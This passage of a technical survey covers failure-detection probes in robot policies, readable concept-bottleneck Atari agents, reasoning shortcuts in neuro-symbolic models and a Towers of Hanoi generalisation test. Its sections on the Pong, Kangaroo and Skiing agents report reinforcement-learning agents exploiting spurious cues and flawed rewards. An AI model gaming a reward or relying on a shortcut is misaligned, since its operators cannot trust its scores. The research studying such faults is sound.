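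Lu and colleagues trained and tested their probes only on successful runs, although monitoring matters most when something goes wrong. In a successful run, the gripper closes around the bowl and lifts it. A probe that detects a closed gripper near the bowl could therefore be mistaken for a probe for `grasped(bowl_1)`, and it would keep indicating a grasp after the bowl had slipped out. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar error on a real robot, where features labeled as holding a pot lid were briefly active in attempts that never grasped it.

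Newer studies include failed runs. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) collected 500 OpenVLA runs on ten harder tasks. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a probe on failed and successful runs to predict whether a run will fail and how, including on new tasks.

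A probe can be a good alarm even if it reads information the policy doesn't use. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared their first progress probe with the normal time for a task and raised an alarm when progress stalled. They tested this on disturbances such as blurred or partly blocked images. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.960, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best competing method, which had trained on examples of other disturbances, scored 0.894.

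Explaining a failure is harder than detecting one. In simulation, Ahmed and colleagues' named features detected π0.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.991 and false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A language model turned the features behind each alarm into a short diagnosis, but identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. On the real robot, detection was much weaker, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds.

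Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor diagnoses to their list of concepts, which did not cover every phase of a task. The autoencoder found its features without labels, but people had fixed the list of possible names in advance, and the monitor ignored any feature that matched none of them. Lu and colleagues' 236 facts have the same limitation. For instance, DIARC has no predicate that could represent a bowl tilting in the gripper and starting to spill.

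Some purposes may not require looking inside the policy. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) tested probes for the robot's goal on instructions that forbade a task. The probes flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which it stalled. They reflected the goal named in the instruction and were no better than checking the instruction for the word "not". When the instruction redirected the robot to another goal, a probe that used only image and text features from outside the policy performed about as well as one inside it. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether the bowl is on the plate could train a classifier on the camera image.

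## A Pong player whose readable policy exposed a fault

Lu and colleagues read facts out of a robot policy that may never use them. A stricter design lets the policy act only on named facts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents this way in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and trained them on nine Atari games. When they read the Pong agent's policy, they found a fault that its high scores had hidden.

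The design is called a successive concept bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. A concept bottleneck is a stage where a system must express what it has detected as human-named properties, and later stages can use only those properties. A SCoBot has one bottleneck for objects and a second for the relations between them.

### From the screen to a joystick movement

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is points won minus points lost, so it lies between −21 and 21. A SCoBot chooses each action in three steps:

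*s* → Ω → Γ → *a*

Here *s* is the last few frames of the game. Ω is a list of objects with their types, current and previous positions, sizes, colours and orientations. Γ contains relations computed from that list, such as D_y(Player, Ball), the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the ball. It can also include some of the object properties unchanged. The action *a* depends only on Γ.

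The part that selects the action starts as a small neural network, which learns by trial and error from the game's points. An algorithm called VIPER then trains a decision tree to copy the network's choices. The tree asks one yes-or-no question after another until it reaches an action. In a skiing game, one decision includes this test:

```
if D_x(Player, Flag1) > 15:
    move RIGHT
```

The skier has to pass between two flags. If the left flag is more than 15 pixels to the skier's right, the skier steers right. Anyone who knows the sport can see that this rule makes sense.

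Only part of the system comes from learning:

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Objects and their properties | OCAtari, a program that reads them from the game's memory |
| Relations such as distance and speed | Functions that people wrote |
| Choice of action | Trial and error over 20 million frames |
| Decision tree | VIPER, copying the trained network |
| Removal of concepts, extra rewards | People |

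A SCoBot is not fully bottom-up, because people supplied the vocabulary and learning only determined how to use it, whereas in DeepSym learning produced both the symbols and the rules. But because every name is correct from the start, a SCoBot is a fair test of whether reading a policy is useful.

An extractor gave the agents object positions, so they never had to recognise a ball in a picture. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents whose actions were still chosen by the neural network learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not report the same test for the trees.

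### The wrong paddle

The Pong agent scored 17.2 on average, slightly more than an ordinary deep network trained on the pixels (16.4) and a human reference player (14.6). These scores don't reveal that the decision tree based the agent's movement on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the *opponent's* paddle, and made little use of information about the ball.

The researchers then noticed that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball. The researchers think the paddle was the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

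To test this, they made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both the SCoBot and the deep network fell to the level of random play. That result alone doesn't show that the deep network relied on the opponent, since a screen with a missing paddle is also unfamiliar. A second version of the game, "lazy enemy", is more informative because the opponent stays visible. It stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back, so its position is not a reliable cue when the agent has to decide where to go.

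Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* that they built this version by overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory. The score of a deep agent trained on ordinary Pong dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 in the altered game. An agent trained on the lazy version from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is not harder to win. Human scores barely changed, from −13.7 to −12.2, but this comparison is of limited use because the players were already losing badly, and the deep agent was still about as good as they were after its score dropped.

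Importance maps, a common way of explaining deep networks, had missed the fault. They show which parts of the screen affect a decision, but not how the network uses them. Here they highlighted both paddles and the ball, so an observer would conclude that the agent was trying to hit the ball past the opponent. The maps are equally consistent with an agent that uses the opponent to find the ball.

The decision tree is evidence about the SCoBot, not about the deep network. It led the researchers to suspect that Pong contains a second cue almost as good as the ball. They could then check other agents for the same fault by changing the game.

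### Editing the agent

The simplest correction was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. The score is the more important result because it shows that the agent can win without knowing where its opponent is, using steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. Its ability to play against the invisible opponent follows almost automatically, since an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same kind of input whether or not the opponent is visible.

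A second correction keeps the opponent in the list but changes the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and report that it no longer relied on the opponent. The extra reward also speeds up early learning. A random player needs about 2,230 steps to win a point, while an agent early in training with the extra reward needed about 820.

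Two other games had faults in the reward itself. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The researchers added a reward for moving along the route to the joey, and the agent then completed the level. In Skiing, the agent loses points for every second and learns only at the end how many gates it has passed. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the flags, the agent stopped between them and stayed there, so they had to add a reward for speed as well. Readable concepts make it easy to write a new reward, but that reward can also be wrong.

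In the scores below, "edited" means that people removed concepts and, in some games, added rewards:

| Game | Deep network | SCoBot, unedited | SCoBot, edited | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |

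In Boxing, the researchers also removed concepts they considered unimportant, but the score fell by more than a quarter.

The paper concludes that SCoBots perform at least as well as deep networks, but this depends on the conditions. All the agents in the table played a version of the games that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. On an older version without these repeats, the researchers' own deep network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo, more than three times the edited SCoBot's score on the newer version. However, a high score in Kangaroo may come only from punching many monkeys, and later tests suggest that this one did.

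### Altered games in 2025 and 2026

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether such faults are common. They took agents trained on 17 ordinary Atari games and ran them on versions that were mostly easier, or that differed only in appearance. These are some of the scores for two of the deep agents, DQN and PPO:

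| Game and change | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 |

With the monkeys gone, the kangaroo could walk to her joey unharmed, but the agents had not learned to go there. In Pong, five of the six deep agents went from winning to losing heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, has a more elaborate network and fell only from 9 to 6. More than 120 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. Their average scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games.

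SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance of any agent, about 20%. New colours hardly affected them or the other agents that work from lists of objects. But most changes to the gameplay still hurt their performance badly, so working from objects did not stop agents from learning the wrong rule. The paper's title also claims more than the evidence supports. The agents were fairly small networks, each trained from scratch on a single game, so we can infer little from their failures about today's large general models.

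Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt at least 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting memory. In tests on 15 of them, agents trained on the rebuilt originals again performed worse on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. Training is now much faster, with an agent that learns from pixels able to play 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can therefore test for it and retrain the agent in one working session. *JAXtari* also warns that some changes alter the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score in those cases doesn't show that the agent had learned a shortcut. The paper cites a newer system, Kintsugi, that repairs policies by editing an executable knowledge base.

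Part of the weakness of object-based agents comes from how they receive positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each object's position on the screen, **p**ᵢ, with its position relative to a chosen anchor, **p**ᵢ − **p**_anchor. In Atari the anchor is usually the player. "A cauldron five pixels to my right" then looks the same to the agent everywhere on the screen, and it has to learn the right response only once. On altered versions of ten games, the changes in score were:

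| Agent | Screen positions | Relative positions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network | −62% | −7% |
| Transformer | −30% | −4% |

An agent that learned from pixels lost 7% in the same test. The 2025 study found much larger losses, but it used a different set of games and different measures, so the results don't conflict. As in the SCoBot experiments, a program supplied perfect object positions. A person also had to choose the anchor. In a game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches with the player as anchor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark.

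These policies are neural networks that nobody can read as rules, so an agent can become more robust without becoming more transparent. Relative positions would not necessarily have prevented the Pong fault either, because the faulty rule already used the distance between the two paddles, which is a relative position but the wrong one.

### What it takes to find the next one

The decision tree did not mark the paddle rule as a mistake, so the researchers had to notice that it was odd. They could do so because everybody knows that a Pong player should watch the ball. Someone reading rules for an unfamiliar task, such as running an electricity network, might accept an equally bad cue as expert knowledge. Testing on altered games can catch such a fault without anyone reading a rule, but the tester has to guess which of many possible alterations to try. In Pong, reading the tree showed the researchers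 which alteration to try.

The policy also gets harder to read as the number of objects grows. Three objects form three pairs, but twenty form 190, and each pair can have several relations. Delfosse and colleagues warn that irrelevant concepts make the tree difficult to inspect, and suggest shallower trees for future work. Their examples each follow the path through the tree at a single moment of a game, which is short enough to read. But a tree with up to ten questions per path can have 1,024 paths, and a bad rule may be on one that nobody has looked at. Removing concepts leaves fewer to inspect, but whoever removes them must already know which ones matter.

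The trees also need people to supply the right relations. Without these relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while the neural networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can work out a distance from two positions internally. Some things also don't fit in a list of objects, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The concepts cannot represent its walls, so a tree built from them could not show whether an agent had learned to find its way around.

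## Driving models whose concepts do not mean what their names say

The Pong agent's concepts matched their names because a program read the objects' positions from the game's memory. Most systems have to learn to recognise concepts in images. Labelling concepts is expensive, so developers often label only the final answers. A network predicts the concepts, fixed rules turn them into an answer, and training adjusts the network until the answers are right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a failure that this training allows, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the answers are correct and obey every rule but the concepts do not match their names.

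### Twenty-seven ways to stop at the right time

In a simplified version of the driving example, a network looks at a dashcam image and predicts two concepts, `pedestrian` and `red_light`. The car stops if either is true and goes if neither is. The only label on each training image is "stop" or "go".

DeepProbLog, one of the systems they discuss, joins a neural network to a logic program that works with probabilities. It computes the probability of an answer *y* for an image *x* as

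P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x),

where the sum runs over every combination *c* of concept values that leads to *y* under the rules. Three combinations lead to "stop": a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. When an image shows a pedestrian, training raises the total probability of the three, but how the network divides it among them makes no difference. A network that always reports a red light in place of a pedestrian scores exactly as well as one that reports the pedestrian.

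A scene contains a pedestrian, a red light, both, or neither, and the network could report each of these situations as any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from true to reported situations. To get every answer right, the network must report an empty scene as empty, because any other report would stop the car. It can report each of the other three situations as any of those three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings get every answer right, and all but the intended one are shortcuts. More images would not reduce this number, because the count already assumes that all four situations occur in training.

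A second label does reduce it. Suppose each image also has a label for whether a pedestrian and a red light are both present. The network must then report "both" when it is true and only then, which leaves four mappings:

| Mapping | Reports a pedestrian alone as | Reports a red light alone as |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | pedestrian | red light |
| Swapped | red light | pedestrian |
| Merged | pedestrian | pedestrian |
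| Merged | red light | red light |

Restricting the network is even more effective here. Suppose the `pedestrian` output can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the `red_light` output only on whether there is a red light. Then `pedestrian` must be false when nobody is there, or the car would stop for an empty scene. It must be true when somebody is there, or the car would drive at a pedestrian who appears without a red light. The same reasoning applies to `red_light`, so only the intended mapping remains, even without the second label. This fails if pedestrians in the training images appear only at red lights, because a `pedestrian` output that is always false then also fits every label.

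### The same concepts in an ambulance

Tests of ordinary stop-or-go decisions cannot reveal the swapped mapping. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of reusing the concepts in an autonomous ambulance, which has an extra rule allowing it to pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

| True scene | Swapped report | Ordinary decision | Emergency decision | Correct emergency decision |
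|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian alone | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Red light alone | pedestrian | stop | **stop** | go |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian. Of the 27 mappings that pass the ordinary test, 15 would send it towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. With the second label, only four mappings pass, and two of them would do this. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) makes the general point that the error appears only on later tasks that reuse the concepts.

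These models give wrong explanations. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system cites a red light that does not exist. Formal checks have the same weakness. An engineer might validly prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but this would not show that it stops for real pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm where people need only accurate answers that comply with the rules. It does harm when people reuse or interpret the concepts, which are the main reasons for wanting them to be readable.

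### When only the intended meaning fits

Let *g* be the true concept values in a scene, α(*g*) the values that the network reports, and β the function by which the rules turn concept values into an answer. In the formal definition, α is a reasoning shortcut if the network can learn it, it differs from the identity, and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of deterministic shortcuts, which report the same situation in the same way every time, is

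Σ_α [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum runs over every α that the network can learn, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and the final −1 removes the intended mapping from the count. A network can also mix several shortcuts and give each some probability. Leakage is a different failure, in which a predicted concept carries information beyond what its name describes.

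The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the situations in the data, the mappings that the network can learn, and any other training objectives. If the driving system had to output the number 2 × `pedestrian` + `red_light`, each combination of the two concepts would have a different answer, so no shortcut could exist.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, derived conditions under which a system that fits its training answers perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. When the rules are fixed, the main condition is that the count of shortcuts is zero. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, images that determine the true concepts, and concepts that determine the answer. Finally, the system must assign a lower probability to its answer when the network divides its probability between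 concept combinations with different answers. DeepProbLog satisfies this condition.

Adding two handwritten digits can meet all of these conditions. If one network reads each digit separately and the data include every pair, the sums fix the meaning of each digit, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. Deciding whether two binary digits differ does not meet the conditions, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer.

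Engineers can look for such ambiguities before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, swapping the two concepts in "pedestrian or red light" leaves the rule unchanged. The paper examines whether exactly one mapping satisfies all the constraints, and its procedure can certify that no shortcut exists. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a benchmark suite that includes a program for estimating the number of shortcuts. To keep the calculation feasible, the program assumes that the network processes each object separately.

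### Correct sums from misread digits

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often models learn possible shortcuts in practice. They trained three kinds of system to add two handwritten digits without labels for the individual digits. The systems used DeepProbLog, the semantic loss (a training penalty for outputs that break the rules), and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. They collected 30 models of each kind that fitted the sums almost perfectly. When one network processed both digits together, between 83% and 100% of the models had learned a shortcut, even though the data contained every pair of digits. None had learned one when the network processed each digit separately.

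Reading each digit separately was not enough in the next test, where training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives a small example of why incomplete training data cause trouble. If the only pairs are 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, a network can read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get both sums right.

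Marconato and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The sums scored 85 to 99, but the digits scored almost zero. The researchers then tried several remedies, with these F1 scores for the digits:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruct the images | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
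| Reward varied predictions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Label every 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward variety and label 4 and 9 | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The same remedy can therefore fix one system and barely help another. The researchers suspect that the semantic loss behaves differently because a separate neural layer predicts its sums, which gives it more freedom. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) also found that how developers couple the rules to the network is critical.

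The driving test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. The system was DeepProbLog:

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Plus a reward for varied predictions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Plus concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Plus both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

For some actions, the first system reported the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained. A developer who looked only at the action score would reject concept labels, because they lowered it by about three points, and would miss the 21-point gain in the concept score. Wrong labels, as well as shortcuts, can lower the concept score. Many of the labels for the concepts behind left turns were wrong, so even the system that learned from them did badly on those concepts.

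### Remedies and their costs

Concept labels attack the problem most directly, but in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each true-or-false concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia need far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, **z**, and averages the lists for the labeled examples of a concept into a prototype, **z**_c. It then assigns probabilities according to distance:

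P(c | x) ∝ exp(−‖**z** − **z**_c‖²).

The sums still guide training, but an image must also lie near the examples of the digit that the network assigns to it. With one labeled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on the even-and-odd task rose from 4 to 96. It reached only 55 with an ordinary network first trained on the same labeled images and more than 150 altered copies. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) likewise uses one labeled image per digit to choose among meanings that fit the sums equally well.

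The method assumes that images of the same concept form clusters, which is easier to achieve with digits than with street scenes. On BDD-OIA, 126 labeled images raised the concept score from 8 to 16, but the scores varied by 13 to 15 points, so the gain is uncertain. These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2023 study, where the starting score was much higher. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no labeled examples and to 42 when two had none.

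A vision-language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but its mistakes would enter the training data. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports such a model's accuracy on the concepts of SDD-OIA, a synthetic driving task with realistic rules. Accuracy was 0% at first. After further training on concept labels, it rose to 37%, or 32% on scenes unlike the training data. The initial zero suggests a strict measure, perhaps one that requires every concept in a scene to be right, but the model's labels would still be poor training data.

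Training on several tasks at once can replace concept labels. Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on a dataset with very few pairs of digits. The digit score was zero for all three systems when they were trained to predict only the sum of the two digits, 38 to 78 when trained to predict only the product, and 98 or more when trained to predict both. Their later overview shows that the choice of task matters, because training a system to predict which digit is larger can leave a shortcut that training it to predict the product removes.

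In the driving example, too, training on both the ordinary and the emergency rule reduces the 27 mappings to four. All four give correct decisions under both rules, but they can still confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light. Adding the label for "both present" leaves only the intended mapping. But somebody has to think of these extra tasks and collect answers for them.

Architectural separation needs no concept labels, and it eliminated the shortcuts in the complete addition data, but it is harder to apply to driving scenes. Developers would have to give each network only the relevant part of the image, because a separate network for `pedestrian` can still respond to red lights if it sees the whole image. Selecting those parts requires hand-drawn boxes or an object detector that makes errors of its own.

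Reconstruction requires that the original image can be recovered from the concepts and details of style. This prevents the network from merging different situations, so it would reduce the 27 driving mappings to six. The swap would remain because it loses no information. Reconstruction also requires training a second network, and Marconato and colleagues consider it impractical for complex scenes, where a pedestrian is hard to isolate from the background.

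Developers who cannot remove the shortcuts can try to make the system flag the affected concepts as uncertain. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several networks, typically five to ten, and encourages them to learn different concept meanings that all lead to the right answers. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence where they disagree. On BDD-OIA, this lowered DeepProbLog's action score from 72 to 70 and raised its concept score from 34 to 42. The calibration error for concepts, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.84 to 0.58. A perfect score would be zero, so users still could not rely on the stated confidence. The estimates are useful for deciding which images people should label next.

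A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, attribute this to the common assumption that the network predicts each concept independently. Suppose the two possibilities are "pedestrian alone" and "red light alone", and they are equally likely. The network must then give each concept a probability of 50%, which implies a 25% chance that neither is there and that the car may go. Training penalizes that answer and pushes the network towards false certainty. Their alternative predicts the concepts in several steps, so that later predictions can depend on earlier ones. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, this single model matches or improves on the ensemble's calibration.

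### Robots that learn by predicting effects

All of these experiments used named concepts and fixed rules, whereas DeepSym's robot learned unnamed codes and its own rules by predicting what would happen to objects. Applying the theory to such robots is therefore largely inference.

The closest reported case is an agent by Umili and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues describe in their overview. The agent receives a rule, such as to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava, and learns from rewards which thing in the picture is which. The rule treats the pickaxe and the gem alike, so the agent can mistake each for the other without performing any worse, but this can do harm on a new task that treats them differently.

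The problem is harder when the rules are learned too. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) found that the concepts and rules can then both be wrong in ways that cancel out, and that existing methods often fail to recover the intended ones even when several remedies are combined. Concept labels, for example, may correct the concepts but leave the rules wrong.

Some features of effect prediction should help. DeepSym has to predict four numbers for each of several actions, which probably works like training on several tasks and rules out more alternatives than a stop-or-go label would. Its codes are also unnamed, so swapping two of them does no harm as long as the rules change with them. A merged code can still cause problems. DeepSym gives cubes and upright cylinders the same code, which is correct for pokes. But if the robot later learned to tip objects over, the cylinder might roll away and the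 cube would not, and renaming the code could not restore that distinction.

UniPred is closer to the driving example because its predicates have names before training starts. If its classifier for "this toy is on the table" had learned "outside the box" instead, it would classify a toy on the floor as on the table. The robot wipes the table only when it is free of toys, so it would not wipe an empty table while a toy was on the floor.

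## Towers of Hanoi as a test of whether learned abstractions generalise

A learned abstraction needs testing on problems that differ from the training problems, because a reasoning shortcut stays hidden until a system meets a task that uses its concepts in a new way. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle provides such a test. A player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is seven for three discs and fifteen for four. The best first move with three discs is to put the smallest on the goal peg, but with four it is to put the smallest on the spare peg. A robot that has only memorised the three-disc solution therefore goes wrong on its first move with four.

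In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a version of the puzzle with coloured blocks and three flat platforms, which are easier to handle than discs and pegs. They compared three controllers that received pictures from the same two cameras. One was a bottom-up hybrid system with a learned PDDL model, an ordinary planner and a diffusion policy for each skill. The other two were copies of π0, a vision-language-action model from 2024. The end-to-end copy received the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" throughout. The planner-guided copy received short commands from a perfect plan, such as to pick up the blue block, and got the next command only after it had carried out the last.

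A script generated the training data. Each copy of π0 trained on 300 episodes, of which 150 were complete three-block solutions and 150 started from random legal arrangements. The symbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a single block and never saw anyone solve the puzzle. Its training took 34 minutes, compared with about 40 hours for each copy of π0, which used roughly 80 times as much energy. The success rates were:

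| Task | Symbolic system | π0, end-to-end | π0, planner-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks, not in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |

### Rules from the shape of a graph

The symbolic system gets its rules by a method from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Each demonstration shows one skill and comes with pictures of the scene before and after. A person labels the skill, for example as "move", and says which pictures show the same situation. This takes no knowledge of planning. The result is a graph whose nodes are situations and whose arrows are the skills that lead from one situation to another. The nodes contain no facts, so the graph does not record where any block is.

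With three blocks and three platforms, the complete graph has 27 nodes, because each block can be on any platform and the rule against placing a larger block on a smaller one fixes the order within a stack. There are 78 legal moves between these nodes.

After removing redundant nodes, the software passes the graph to an answer set programming solver, a program that searches for solutions to a list of logical conditions. The solver looks for the simplest set of predicates and operators σ, together with objects and starting facts *I*, for which

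G(σ, I) ≅ G.

Here *G* is the observed graph, G(σ, I) is the graph of every situation the rules allow, and ≅ means the two have the same shape. Rules that allowed a large block on a small one would produce extra nodes, and rules that were too strict would omit some. If there are several graphs, one set of rules must fit them all.

The operators have slots for objects, and a fourth block is one more object that can fill them. The planner can solve the longer puzzle with the same operators, provided it also receives the facts about the new block, such as which blocks are smaller.

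The solver's predicates have no names. Lorang, Huemer and colleagues (2026), in *Build on Priors*, applied the method to a real forklift and published the raw rules. One of them, in a slightly tidier layout, is:

```
a2(x1, x2)
  requires: p3(x2), p4(x1)
  removes:  p4(x1)
  adds:     p1(), p5(x1, x2)
```

The researchers read this as unloading: before the action, the forklift is at location `x2` carrying pallet `x1`, and afterwards the forks are free and the pallet is at `x2`. This is easy to follow, but it depends on a complete graph. When they removed one node and two arrows, the solver still produced rules that a planner could use, but their best translation of those rules included conditions such as `(at x2 x2)`, which places an object at itself.

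Unnamed predicates also make it harder to set a new task. Users of the forklift normally choose a start and a goal from pictures taken during training. If no picture fits, they have to work out what the solver's predicates mean and write the state in them. A four-block tower would have matched no training picture, so somebody probably had to do this for the Hanoi test.

### Seven moves and fifteen moves

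A robot can fail this puzzle by choosing a wrong move or by dropping a block, and the success rates alone do not separate the two. Some arithmetic helps. If a robot always chooses the right move and carries out each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *m* moves with probability *p*ᵐ. The single-move results then predict:

| System | Three blocks, predicted | Observed | Four blocks, predicted | Observed |
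|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic system | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| π0, end-to-end | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0, planner-guided | 3% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |

On three blocks, the end-to-end model did almost as well as a robot that always chose the correct move but failed to execute 13% of its moves. Execution errors could therefore account for most of the model's failures, even if it had learned the right abstractions. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to poor execution. The model often retried a missed grasp but kept failing to reach the right position.

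The result with four blocks is different. At a 12% success rate, about six of 50 runs would succeed, and the chance of none succeeding would be about one in 700. The model appeared to replay its three-block routine, moving the smallest block to the right-hand platform when it belonged in the middle. This is a real failure to generalise, but it is unsurprising because the model had never seen four blocks and received the same instruction as before.

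The assumption that moves are independent is only roughly right. Many three-block runs failed within the first few moves, and most of the rest finished. If every move carried the same independent risk of failure, the failures would have been more spread out. Some arrangements of blocks may have been hard from the start, so the close match between 38% and 34% is partly luck. The calculation still shows that ordinary fumbling is common enough to account for most of the gap on three blocks.

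The planner-guided copy had perfect plans, so none of its failures were planning errors. Its zero success rate on three blocks is about what its success rate on single moves predicts. With four blocks, it was told to put the first block in the middle, but it too headed for the right-hand platform. The block landed in the middle only when the gripper happened to let go on the way past. As in Grant and colleagues' tests of π0.5, the familiar scene seems to have influenced the controller more than the instruction did, and a symbolic plan is of little use to a controller that works this way.

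Duggan and colleagues did not expect the planner-guided copy to do worse than the end-to-end one. They suggest that the planner-guided copy moved less precisely because each short command covered a variety of situations, while the end-to-end copy partly memorised one long routine. Their training script also applied a conversion meant for absolute positions to data that were already relative. They kept this default setting and report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

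### What each system received

The paper describes the symbolic system as learning without manually specified task rules. Nobody wrote down the size rule, but it was implicit in a list of feasible transitions between stacking tasks that people supplied as part of the training data. The π0 models did not get this list. It may have mattered a good deal, because fifty demonstrations of single moves could not have shown all 78 legal moves. The method also assumes that the graph is complete and free of errors, so every missing arrow is evidence that a move is forbidden.

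The symbolic system also had an advantage in movement. It used an object detector trained on these blocks, and each skill received the positions, relative to the gripper, of only the objects its operator specified. To move the blue block to the middle platform, for example, the diffusion policy received only the positions of that block and that platform, so a fourth block elsewhere on the table would not change its input. π0 worked from whole camera images, in which a four-block tower looks unlike anything in its training data. The experiment therefore compares two complete designs that differ in more than the planner.

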